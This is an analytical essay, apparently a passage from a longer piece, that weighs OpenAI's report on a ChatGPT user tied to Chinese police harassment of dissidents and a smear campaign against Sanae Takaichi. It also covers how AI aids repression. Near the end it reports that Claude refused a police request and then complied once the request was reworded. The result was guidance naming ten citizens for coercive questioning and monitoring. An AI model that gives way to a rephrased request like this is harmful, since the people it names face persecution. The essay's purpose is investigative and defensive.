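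An address can also help people put pressure on a target's landlord. Jie told Chen that his American landlord, under pressure from the Communist Party, had made him move out because of his activism. Chen gave no details of the pressure, and the landlord's account isn't public. If Jie is right, Chinese officials or their helpers have had some success in the United States with a method that, in China, depends on police power.

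### How targets describe the harm

The user's drafts listed dissidents' mental health as a target, but OpenAI could not measure what the operators achieved. It could see that some targets' accounts were still active, but that doesn't show how frightened their owners were.

Two people who protested against Xi Jinping's visit to San Francisco in November 2023 have described different reactions to intimidation. Anna Kwok, who runs the Hong Kong Democracy Council, said the following month, "I no longer feel safe to continue doing my advocacy work", according to Radio Free Asia's *Pro-Beijing 'thugs' tormented Xi protesters, activists say* (2023). Jie said from his hospital bed in 2026 that he would not stop unless somebody killed him.

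Both were speaking after physical violence, so we can't tell from their words how much harm online attacks do by themselves. Jie was defiant, but in the same recordings he said he had kept his phone in a protective box for two days because he feared electronic interference and monitoring. Friends had been calling and writing to ask how he was, and he answered them all with one video.

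## How far the claims can be believed

A reader who infers a Chinese state campaign against dissidents from one ChatGPT account has to accept four premises: the user works with Chinese law enforcement, the status reports describe real operations, those operations happened as described, and they reflect state policy. Any of the first three could be true and the next one false. For example, a police employee could add invented successes to a report, and one provincial office could have come up with a real operation itself.

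Small doubts about each premise can add up to a large doubt about the whole claim. If each of the four premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true when the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. The 80 per cent is only an illustration, and the evidence is much better for some operations than for others. Some conclusions also need fewer premises. For example, somebody may have posed as an immigration official to frighten a dissident even if Beijing had no policy of doing so.

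### The user's link to the police

The public evidence that the user works with Chinese law enforcement is thin. CyberScoop noted that the activity involved a single account, and only OpenAI has seen the full drafts and whatever records it holds on the account. An impostor or a contractor could have written in the voice of a police office.

OpenAI seems to need more than vocabulary to make this link. Its June threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes another group of Chinese users who repeatedly used the language of China's public security system. They asked for risk assessments of protests, police-related incidents and crowd movements in Shanghai, but OpenAI wrote that it could not establish which institution they worked for. Its firmer wording in February suggests that it had better evidence about the earlier user, but readers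 have to take this on trust.

The June report also makes it more plausible that the user was a contractor. It describes a second group of accounts that probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. A contractor might exaggerate to keep a client.

The February user's decision to paste secret reports into an American chatbot wasn't unusual, since both groups in the June report also asked ChatGPT to edit work reports. The user's link to law enforcement is probably real, though their exact job is unknown.

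### Whether the drafts describe real work

The user's drafts were presumably for superiors, so Lyngaas's statement that the user treated ChatGPT "like a diary" is misleading, because people usually write diaries for themselves. Officials who have to show results have a reason to exaggerate those results. US prosecutors allege that supervisors in the Beijing "912" group tracked each officer's performance and rewarded some of them, which would give officers this incentive.

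However, the user also recorded failures in the drafts, noting that platforms had removed many of the operation's accounts and that few posts had drawn much response. Like the admission about the unfinished county court forgery, these details make it less likely that the user made the operations up. They are weaker evidence that every number is right, because an official padding a genuine report might include a few setbacks to make the rest more believable.

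Some claims are also easier to exaggerate than others. A superior who doubts that a hashtag exists can search for it, but has no similar way to check whether a dissident in California became frightened and stopped posting.

### The operation against Sanae Takaichi

OpenAI found the best evidence for the user's claims in an operation against a foreign politician rather than a dissident. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's first female prime minister. She had publicly criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. ChatGPT refused to help with the user's six-part plan, but at the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

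The status report covered five of the six parts. It left out Inner Mongolia, the subject that had apparently provoked the campaign. OpenAI then looked for public material that matched:

| Part of the mid-October plan | In the status report? | Public material |
|---|---|---|
| Post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi | Yes | Hostile memes, videos and posts |
| Attack her stance on immigration, partly through emails to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents | Yes | Posts on the theme; no emails reported |
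| Stir up pressure over the cost of living, using fake accounts and local internet users | Yes | Posts about economic strain |
| Accuse her of far-right leanings | Yes | Memes and a matching hashtag |
| Stir up anger at US tariffs, to distract from relations with China | Yes | Memes about Japanese agriculture |
| Spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia | No | None reported |

The evidence for the immigration and cost-of-living posts is weaker than the evidence for the memes about the far right and tariffs. Sasha Baker mentioned both themes in OpenAI's policy newsletter, but the threat report contains no examples of either. The user also claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support. OpenAI doesn't name them, and none appears to have come forward.

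The hashtag is the most specific match. According to the status report, the operation had launched a set of hashtags, including a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found small numbers of posts with this hashtag from late October on X, the Japanese art-sharing site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot. One meme placed Takaichi in a photograph with Mitsuhiro Kimura, the representative of the Japanese nationalist group Issuikai, with the claim that the two had met secretly. Another, about American beef taking over the Japanese market, had a Chinese title and a Japanese caption, a mixture that a Japanese campaigner would be unlikely to produce.

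The accounts were new. Somebody opened a YouTube channel on 27 October and posted a video of Takaichi the same day under the English title "Right-wing Symbiotes". A Pixiv user also made all their posts on 27 October, and somebody registered a Blogspot account that month. Meta had reported Spamouflage activity on Pixiv and Blogspot in 2023.

In November, OpenAI found accounts posting the same memes with a second hashtag, which had the same meaning as the first but was in more natural Japanese. The owner of the YouTube channel reposted the October video with the original hashtag on 6 November and with the new one on 18 November. This suggests that the operators had noticed their awkward Japanese and corrected it.

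Some of these accounts also criticised Takaichi in English after she suggested that Japan could give military help if China attacked Taiwan. Taiwan News reported that she called such an attack a potential "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. After that, many people in China had their own reasons to criticise her, so the October posts are better evidence for the user's story than the November ones.

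### Taking credit for other people's posts

The user might have found these posts online and claimed credit for them in a report. This is a serious possibility for the false obituary of Jie Lijian, which a news article had described two years earlier. This explanation fits the Takaichi case badly because the user proposed the campaign's themes in mid-October, and the matching posts that OpenAI found began in late October. Anyone could have guessed that Takaichi's opponents would call her far-right, but tariffs were a less obvious line of attack because the United States had imposed them.

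The posts were also very hard to notice. By 28 November, no version of the YouTube video had more than four views, so someone who wanted to claim credit for another person's success would have been very unlikely to choose this operation. They would also have had little reason to add that platforms had taken down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, a number that only the operators or the platforms were likely to know.

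One X account connects the hashtag with two of the user's other targets, Teacher Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. On 19 November the account's owner posted five attacks on Takaichi with the original hashtag and a sixth without it. The account's only earlier activity was nine replies, posted from 13 to 17 January 2025, to one post in which Teacher Li quoted a Safeguard Defenders study. The replies insulted Li and the group and accused them of being foreign spies. One meme attacked the group's research director, Dinah Gardner, and another attacked its founder, Peter Dahlin.

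A Japanese opponent of Takaichi would have had little reason to spend a week in January abusing a Chinese dissident and a human rights group, but someone targeting a series of Beijing's critics would have had a reason to. OpenAI also cites public reports linking China's security forces to earlier campaigns against Li and Safeguard Defenders.

None of this shows that the user's own colleagues wrote the posts. Headquarters could have sent the same orders to several provinces, and the user could have reported another team's work as their own. That would explain the plan, the hashtag and the X account equally well. Which team wrote the posts would matter to a prosecutor trying to identify the operators, but it wouldn't affect whether the campaign was real.

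A harder problem is that the argument depends on dates only OpenAI can check. Anyone can look for the posts, but outsiders can't confirm that the user sent the plan in mid-October. OpenAI has misdated at least one event. It wrote in a caption that Chinese police had arrested Dahlin a few days before the replies of January 2025, but it linked to a Guardian article from January 2016. That error doesn't affect the Takaichi case, and a company is less likely to misdate its own records than somebody else's arrest. Still, an outside researcher with access to the drafts could settle the matter quickly.

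OpenAI could also have found matches by luck. The user referred to more than 100 tactics, and an investigator who searches for enough claims will eventually find something that fits. OpenAI doesn't say how many searches failed, or whether it found the other hashtags in the set. This objection would be strong for a vague claim, such as one about insulting comments, but it is weak for a rare phrase in awkward Japanese that appeared in the same few days as the report describing it.

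### Ranking the claims

The table ranks the user's main claims by how well public evidence supports that the events happened. It does not assess who was responsible. "Matched" means OpenAI found public material with a distinctive feature the user had described. "Consistent" means public facts fit the claim but have other plausible explanations.

| Claim | Support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi | Matched | Which unit ran it |
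| Website exposing dissidents' personal details | Matched | Who built it |
| Lookalike accounts of Hui Bo | Matched | Who made them |
| False death of Jie Lijian | Matched | The user could have read about it |
| Smear of Wang Dan and two others | Matched | Who started it |
| Attacks on Teacher Li and Safeguard Defenders | Consistent | OpenAI gives few details of what the user claimed |
| Thousands of false reports against Hui | Consistent | Only X can see the reports |
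| Hundreds of operators across several provinces | Consistent | Nobody has checked the figures |
| Posing as US immigration officials | User's word | No date, place, name or witness |
| Forging county court documents | User's word, quoting an official | No court, platform or document |
| Arrest and police pressure inside China | User's word | No names or records |

The matches in the upper rows make the claims in the lower rows somewhat more credible. A user who correctly described a hashtag that almost nobody had seen evidently had access to real information about covert operations, so their other claims are more believable than an anonymous stranger's would be.

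But this argument has limits, because the claims that OpenAI could check differ from those it couldn't. All of the matches concern material posted online. Even a dishonest official would have reason to describe a hashtag accurately if a superior could look it up, and would exaggerate where nobody could check. The user may also have known about the online work directly but about the immigration warning only from office talk. The user was openly repeating somebody else's account of the court documents.

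The immigration and county court claims are plausible but unproven. The dissident could confirm the first by describing the warning, and the platform could confirm the second by searching its files for a county court document that matched no real case. Until then, a careful writer would attribute both claims to the ChatGPT user whenever they come up.

### State policy or one province's practice

Axios reported that Ben Nimmo, the OpenAI investigator, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained". According to Lyngaas, Nimmo also told reporters that they were what modern Chinese transnational repression looks like and said, "It's industrialized." Baker wrote that the work appeared to be part of routine state security practice.

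The drafts give some support to this view. They included regular updates, at least one of them monthly, and referred to similar teams in other provinces. But they came from one user in one province, who may have known little about the others. The best evidence of a national policy comes from sources that did not rely on the ChatGPT user. In 2023, Meta tied Spamouflage to Chinese law enforcement, and US prosecutors charged 34 Chinese police officers with harassing dissidents.

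This evidence points to a policy of using fake accounts to harass critics abroad, but not to a policy of impersonating American officials or forging American court papers. The user described each of these happening once, and the official's comment that the forgery "showed potential" sounds like it's about an experiment. Local officers may have tried it without asking anyone in Beijing. OpenAI goes too far when it writes that one user's activity gives a "clear and consistent picture" of how Chinese law enforcement approaches such operations.

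OpenAI also has its own interests. It competes with Chinese AI companies and presents its products as "democratic AI". In the same newsletter, Baker argued that the advantage in AI would go partly to "whoever sets the defaults", which suits an American company seeking influence in Washington. In June, OpenAI reported that Chinese accounts had been attacking the construction of American data centres, which the company needs. A network of fake accounts connected to one of the operations had also targeted OpenAI itself, falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

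These interests are a good reason to be wary of OpenAI's broad conclusions, but a weaker reason to doubt the particular matches. Anyone could have searched for the hashtag or the lookalike accounts, and a company caught inventing them would have suffered serious consequences. OpenAI also published facts that make the campaign look less impressive, including how few people saw the posts. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who is now a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Lyngaas that the report "clearly demonstrates" China's use of AI in information operations, but he was reacting to OpenAI's findings rather than checking them independently.

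### What the operations achieved

Hardly anyone seems to have seen the attacks on Takaichi. The posts on X and Pixiv typically drew no likes, shares or comments, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI warned that its sample was probably incomplete because platforms had already removed many accounts. The missing posts could have reached more people, but there was little time for that on accounts that lasted only a few days.

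New accounts face this problem whatever they post. In a Russian case in the same publication, somebody used ChatGPT to write seven posts from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One post, on an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, on an account with 827 followers, had 57. An operation that keeps losing its accounts has to start again with almost no followers each time.

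The user's own figures suggest that the wider campaign did poorly as well. Fewer than 150 of the unit's more than 50,000 posts drew over 300 shares or comments. The unit posted on over 200 Western platforms, so more than a quarter of them can't have had even one such post. The figures may overstate the campaign's reach, since the user doesn't seem to have said how many of the shares and comments came from the unit's own fake accounts. But they don't show how many posts reached a few dozen real people.

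OpenAI rated the Russian case on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an influence operation has spread, but gave the Chinese case no rating. This was sensible, because much of the Chinese operation's work was meant to intimidate a few people rather than to spread, so readers could infer little about repression from low reach.

The user claimed that some of this pressure worked. In the drafts, the user described dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely, and others whose accounts platforms had taken down. OpenAI wrote that readers should not take these claims lightly, given the physical and psychological harassment that the user also described. However, the X accounts of Teacher Li, Hui Bo and @xu96175836 were still active on 30 November 2025.

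Those three accounts can't show whether the operations silenced other targets, because OpenAI could only check targets it could identify. It doesn't name any of the dissidents who supposedly gave up, so nobody can look for them. Even with a name, an investigator could only tell that an account had gone quiet, and people stop posting for many reasons. The evidence supports concluding only that the operations failed to silence at least three of their targets and may have silenced others.

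### Beijing's denial and the response of Teacher Li's team

China's government denied the allegations without discussing any of them in detail. When a reporter raised them at the foreign ministry's daily news conference on 26 February 2026, the spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was "not familiar" with the matter and did "not see any basis for this accusation", according to Bloomberg journalist Savov in *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*. Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026) reports that she rejected the allegations as groundless on Friday, the following day.

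The Chinese Foreign Ministry's official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026* (2026), does not include the exchange. The ministry's transcript for 27 February doesn't either, so press reports are the best available source for what Mao said. Lyngaas also asked the Chinese embassy in Washington for comment, but his story contains no reply.

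The denial is weak evidence either way, because Mao would probably have said much the same whether or not the allegations were true, and even if she had never heard of them. A denial would carry more weight if it addressed something specific, such as who made the hashtag.

Teacher Li's team took the opposite view in its *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The team said OpenAI's findings confirmed what dissidents abroad had experienced for years, and argued that the people behind the harassment were not an ordinary hacker group or a spontaneous mob.

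Li's team has direct knowledge of the abuse his account receives, so it is a good witness to the harassment, but not a separate source on who organised it. The team's statement says the ChatGPT user's report documented 300 operators in one province and more than 300 foreign platforms. Both figures come from that user through OpenAI, so the statement does not corroborate them.

### Errors in the press coverage

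The user described one unfinished attempt to use forged court papers, on one platform, but several news summaries make it sound more successful. Particle News' *OpenAI details Chinese state linked AI operation targeting dissidents and foreign officials* lists forged court papers "to force post removals" among the documented tactics. A Briefly article, quoting Business Insider, refers to "instances" in which operatives sent forgeries to "platforms", and doesn't mention that the attempt was unfinished. Taiwan News described the attempt correctly, and Lyngaas carefully called it "an effort".

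Briefly also describes the banned account as "a Chinese government ChatGPT account". OpenAI linked it to an individual and did not say that any government office had opened it or approved its use.

Other errors concern what ChatGPT did. The headline of HEAL Security's *OpenAI Confirms that Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT to Launch Cyberattacks* describes "cyber special operations" as hacking, although most of the tactics in the drafts were propaganda or harassment. Jiji Press reported that the user had asked ChatGPT to post negative comments about Takaichi, but the user had asked for help with a plan that included posting them. OECD's *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the impersonation of US officials and the false death notices "AI-enabled actions", but OpenAI reported no use of AI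 in either. An AI system wrote the OECD's summary, according to a label on the page.

Numbers and job titles have also changed in the retelling. Asia Business Daily attributed the tactics to China's "judicial authorities", which normally suggests courts, not police. It also reported hundreds of thousands of posts on Chinese social media, though the user had claimed millions.

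## What AI did and did not do

As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, ChatGPT only edited status reports for the user. It refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that ChatGPT forged the county court papers, wrote a script for the fake immigration officials or produced Jie Lijian's obituary. The user claimed that colleagues were using other AI models, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

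### Planning, content, monitoring and paperwork

An AI model could help with an operation like this by planning it, making the content, monitoring the targets or doing the paperwork. The evidence is different for each job:

| Job | What ChatGPT did | Evidence that operators used other models |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Refused to plan the Takaichi campaign | None beyond press speculation |
| Making content | Nothing that OpenAI could find online | AI labels on four cartoons; the user's claims |
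| Monitoring targets | Nothing reported | The user's claims |
| Paperwork | Edited and polished status reports | The user's claims |

Press reports speculated about how the Takaichi campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* says the group likely prepared it with a different model. The Week's *China could be co-opting ChatGPT to suppress dissidents* quotes Axios's report that the operators probably used Chinese models on their own machines. OpenAI said only that the operators seemed to have run the campaign without ChatGPT. The user had worked out six themes before asking for help, so an official could have finished the plan without any AI.

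The posts that OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models. The best public sign of AI-made content is on Pixiv, where one account posted five cartoons on one day of the Takaichi campaign and the site listed four of them as AI-generated. The label doesn't identify the model. The user also mentioned AI as a way to write and translate content, and once as a way to fake screenshots to support false reports.

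The user's own account is the only evidence that AI was used for monitoring. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8. The first two are Chinese language models, which could translate or summarise a dissident's posts. YOLOv8, a non-Chinese model, finds objects in pictures, so police could use it to search thousands of photographs for a protest banner. Experimenting with these models does not amount to routine use, but OpenAI also wrote that the user's updates referred to "systematic use" of AI.

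Anyone can download these three models and run them locally, where no outside company can see the requests or block the user. OpenAI therefore can't rule out that a local model helped to forge the court papers. It could have checked whether the banned account had made them with ChatGPT, and would probably have reported it if so, since the same publication includes a fake lawyer's card that its models made for scammers. But it could have missed forgeries made from a colleague's account that it had not linked to the user.

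### Whether the case shows AI strengthening repression

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, thinks the case clearly shows China using AI to improve its information operations. He also told Lyngaas that the AI competition between the United States and China extends to how Beijing runs "the day-to-day of their surveillance and information apparatus".

Horowitz is right that the user made AI part of an office routine. It is much less clear whether AI improved the operations, because nobody has compared their results with and without it. A better-edited report might please a superior without making the operations any more effective at intimidating dissidents.

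In its *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Teacher Li's team made the stronger claim that OpenAI had confirmed that the Communist Party was using AI for cyberattacks and online harassment. OpenAI did match some of the harassment to public material. But apart from the labelled cartoons, which mocked a Japanese politician, its only evidence that AI played a part was the user's own account.

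People had used all the main tactics before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Matthew Ziburis posed as an Olympic official in 2021, Michael Arnstein was forging court orders by 2014, and the Vietnamese network was filing mass false reports by 2021. Facebook pages falsely announced Jose Maria Sison's death in February 2022. The hoax about Jie came later, in August 2023, but faking an obituary and gravestone photographs requires only ordinary image editing.

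Several of these earlier attempts failed because of problems that AI would not have fixed. Arthur Liu became suspicious because Ziburis asked for passport numbers, and a more fluent caller making the same request would also have raised suspicion. A language model can write a convincing county court judgment, but the case still won't appear on the court's docket.

The case therefore offers little evidence that AI made these tactics possible, or even that it made them work better. CyberScoop's account seems to fit the evidence better: in most cases, it reported, the people behind such operations use AI in limited ways, to amplify what they were already doing.

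### Stronger evidence from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides better evidence that AI helps repression. It describes Chinese police and state security units that used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to watch dissidents. Anthropic could see the work itself, whereas OpenAI had mostly seen descriptions of work done elsewhere.

A city's cyber police unit used Claude to run a system that collected posts, queried a government surveillance database and sent daily reports to supervisors. The system tracked Teacher Li's account, among others. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on overseas dissidents and wrote a manual to teach its staff the method. It also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, which would help anyone who wanted to photograph or confront the marchers.

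Anthropic also reported that a Chinese unit collecting intelligence on religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to one office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The ChatGPT case lacks such a comparison of staffing before and after AI. However, Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned the unit's earlier size.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Cheaper surveillance could still expose many less prominent people to monitoring. Police who have to pay analysts by the hour will concentrate on someone like Teacher Li, but they may also open files on his followers if AI can produce each file in minutes.

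### What AI could add to the user's tactics

The most obvious thing AI adds is language ability. An operator who poses as an American official over the phone or by email needs good English, which many Chinese police officers presumably don't have. Anthropic describes a Chinese user who spoke no Arabic and spent several days trying to recruit informants among people in Syria with access to Uyghur armed units. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the deception for mistakes. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. The same method would work for a false immigration warning sent by text message.

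AI can also help impostors change how they look. In a separate case, OpenAI banned users, probably in China, who had asked ChatGPT how to install FaceFusion, a program that can swap faces in live video. ChatGPT answered from the program's public documentation. The users were writing to American officials and analysts in the name of a consulting firm, and OpenAI did not connect them with the police user.

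AI could also make lookalike accounts more convincing. The copies of Hui Bo's account relied on his name and picture. Anthropic found that people linked to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate his style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. A copy of Hui's account that also imitated how he argues could deceive his contacts as well as clutter search results.

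A model could write a thousand false reports in different words, which would make them harder to recognise as duplicates. One Iranian unit used Claude to build a bot that files mass reports on Telegram. The Chinese user who was recruiting in Syria also planned a mass reporting campaign against Uyghur journalists abroad, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it took place. Even with varied wording, operators would still need many accounts, and a platform could notice that the accounts acted together.

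### Forgeries that models did make

According to OpenAI, the scammers who posed as American lawyers and the FBI's complaint centre used ChatGPT to forge attorney registration records and the bar association card, and to write bogus confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking outside help. Most of the time they used it to translate messages, sometimes asking for "American English" or the style of a lawyer. Without translation, they could not have held the conversation that the forged card supported.

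Russian operators have made forgeries for a wider public. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings in a campaign in Latin America aimed mainly at damaging Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

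OpenAI found possible connections between that campaign and Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group's influence work. Anthropic linked Politology to a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who had used Claude and original design files to forge communications from the country's defence ministry and gendarmerie. If both connections are real, Politology used two American companies' models to produce forgeries.

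A fake leak is easier to pass off as real than a fake court order. Readers can't look up a leaked document in a register, and they would expect its supposed author to deny it whether or not it was real. But a platform employee who receives a county court judgment can call the clerk to verify it. AI is therefore more useful to forgers who want to mislead the public than to those who want an account removed, at least while platforms check court orders.

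Even in the Russian case, the forgeries' reach seems to have depended on how the operators distributed them. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that efforts to place false stories in established media reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", though AI made some of the work easier.

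### What refusal achieves

ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the attacks on Takaichi. It may have slowed the operators or lowered the quality of their posts, since their first hashtag was in awkward Japanese that a good model could have corrected. But the campaign's brand-new accounts are a simpler explanation for its few views, so the refusal probably contributed little to its failure.

The effect of later refusals is also unclear. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that the group at a private Chinese technology company had asked its models for short comments insulting Teacher Li, and that they had refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. OpenAI didn't say whether ChatGPT wrote milder comments or whether the group got the insults elsewhere, though insults are easy to write without help.

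The second Chinese group in that report asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos and send risk alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but offered no ideas for collecting it. This partial refusal was probably useful, because collecting the posts is the harder part to build.

Refusals can also fail. Anthropic admits that Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but complied when the user, whom Anthropic linked to a police academy, made the request in a different form. The guidance Claude then wrote named ten private citizens as targets for measures including coercive questioning and close monitoring. In another of the Chinese police cases, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

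In the Central African case, the Russian-speaking user asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, which may have protected those people from arrest. The user then continued the propaganda with claims attributed to anonymous sources.

A determined operator can also change models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an actor whose operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 and who later appeared in a case Anthropic exposed. Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards caused them too much trouble. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a system for intercepting the country's phone traffic. Anthropic banned the account, but the state intelligence service was already running the system on local models.

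The February user apparently chose to use ChatGPT for the paperwork, even though colleagues were trying local models, whose use no American company could see. When OpenAI found Chinese operators using its models again in June, it called this ironic and said it could not determine the reason. Convenience and better writing are plausible explanations.

### Why operators keep giving chatbots their paperwork

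Operators had been doing this for some time. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers described Chinese propagandists who used ChatGPT to write posts and comments, as well as performance reviews for their bosses, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). Another Chinese operation was using it to write marketing materials about its own work. That October, suspected Chinese government operatives were asking ChatGPT for help with proposals for surveillance tools, according to Lyngaas and Sciutto's *Suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to shape mass surveillance proposals*.

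OpenAI said the Russian accounts in the October 2026 case appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, NPR reported. The Iranian operators also used it to draft internal reports, and they were still placing articles that month. Some operators were evidently still using American chatbots for such documents after the publicity in February.

Anthropic points out that an AI company may see an operation during preparation, before any posts are circulating. Most of the operations OpenAI saw through the February user had already ended, some of them two years earlier, but OpenAI also learned about offline work that no social media company would have seen.

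### Whether ChatGPT should have edited the reports

ChatGPT refused to plan the Takaichi campaign in mid-October but edited a report on the same campaign about two weeks later. This looks inconsistent, because a model that recognises a request to smear a politician as wrong could also recognise a description of the smear as wrong.

The best argument for ChatGPT editing the user's text is that it did little harm and helped expose the operations. They had already taken place, so smoother prose could not make them worse. If ChatGPT had refused, the user might have switched to a local model, in which case the public would never have heard about the immigration warning or the court papers.

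The user came back after ChatGPT refused a request. That request had also revealed the six-part plan, because OpenAI could read what the user asked whether or not ChatGPT helped. One user's persistence proves little about others, but it weakens the argument that a model has to cooperate for its maker to learn anything. OpenAI doesn't claim that it let the editing continue in order to watch the user. It searched for matching accounts in late November, and it hasn't said when it noticed the user or when it closed the account.

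Some paperwork does direct harm because people use it to choose their next target. The Cambodian romance scammers described in OpenAI's February publication had ChatGPT generate daily reports that listed each victim with a "kill" value, the scammers' estimate of how much they could take in a final payment. The list of ten citizens that Claude produced served the same purpose and is worse.

A sensible rule would be for a model to refuse to write any document that helps someone choose, locate or pressure a target, even if the user calls it a report. It is less clear whether a model should polish a report on a finished operation, but refusing still seems better when the report plainly describes persecution, because a police office that spends less time writing reports has more time to persecute people. Investigators would lose less information from a refusal than it first appears, since the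 user's request already contains the draft.

### Detection and users' privacy

OpenAI could expose the user only because it could read a customer's drafts. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services and hopes its findings will help other developers, governments and civil society. The people the February user described as targets had an obvious interest in learning about that user's activity.

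Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that conversations with AI should have legal protection like that of conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Exposing the police user doesn't necessarily conflict with that position. In the United States, attorney-client privilege doesn't cover a client who wants help with a crime or fraud, and a similar exception for chatbots could cover someone planning to harass dissidents.

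But a person or an automated system has to read a conversation to find out whether the exception applies. Dissidents use chatbots too, and an activist who asks ChatGPT to polish an asylum statement gives OpenAI the same access that the police user did. The statement may name relatives in China, and a hacker, a dishonest employee or a government with a legal demand might obtain it. Dissidents with such secrets have as much reason as the police to prefer a model on their own machine.

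OpenAI limited the damage to the user's privacy by paraphrasing the drafts and withholding the user's name. Other users' privacy depends heavily on how an investigation starts. After a lead from Meta, OpenAI began investigating a Russian-linked account that wrote about African politics, and Anthropic found a Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI. Following a tip exposes fewer innocent people than scanning every conversation, but it will miss operations that nobody outside the company has noticed.

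OpenAI hasn't explained which method led it to the police user. It could do so in general terms without helping anyone evade detection. It could also publish how many accounts its staff read in a year and how many of those turned out to be harmless. Without such figures, users can see what OpenAI finds through monitoring but can't judge how much of their own writing it reads in the process.
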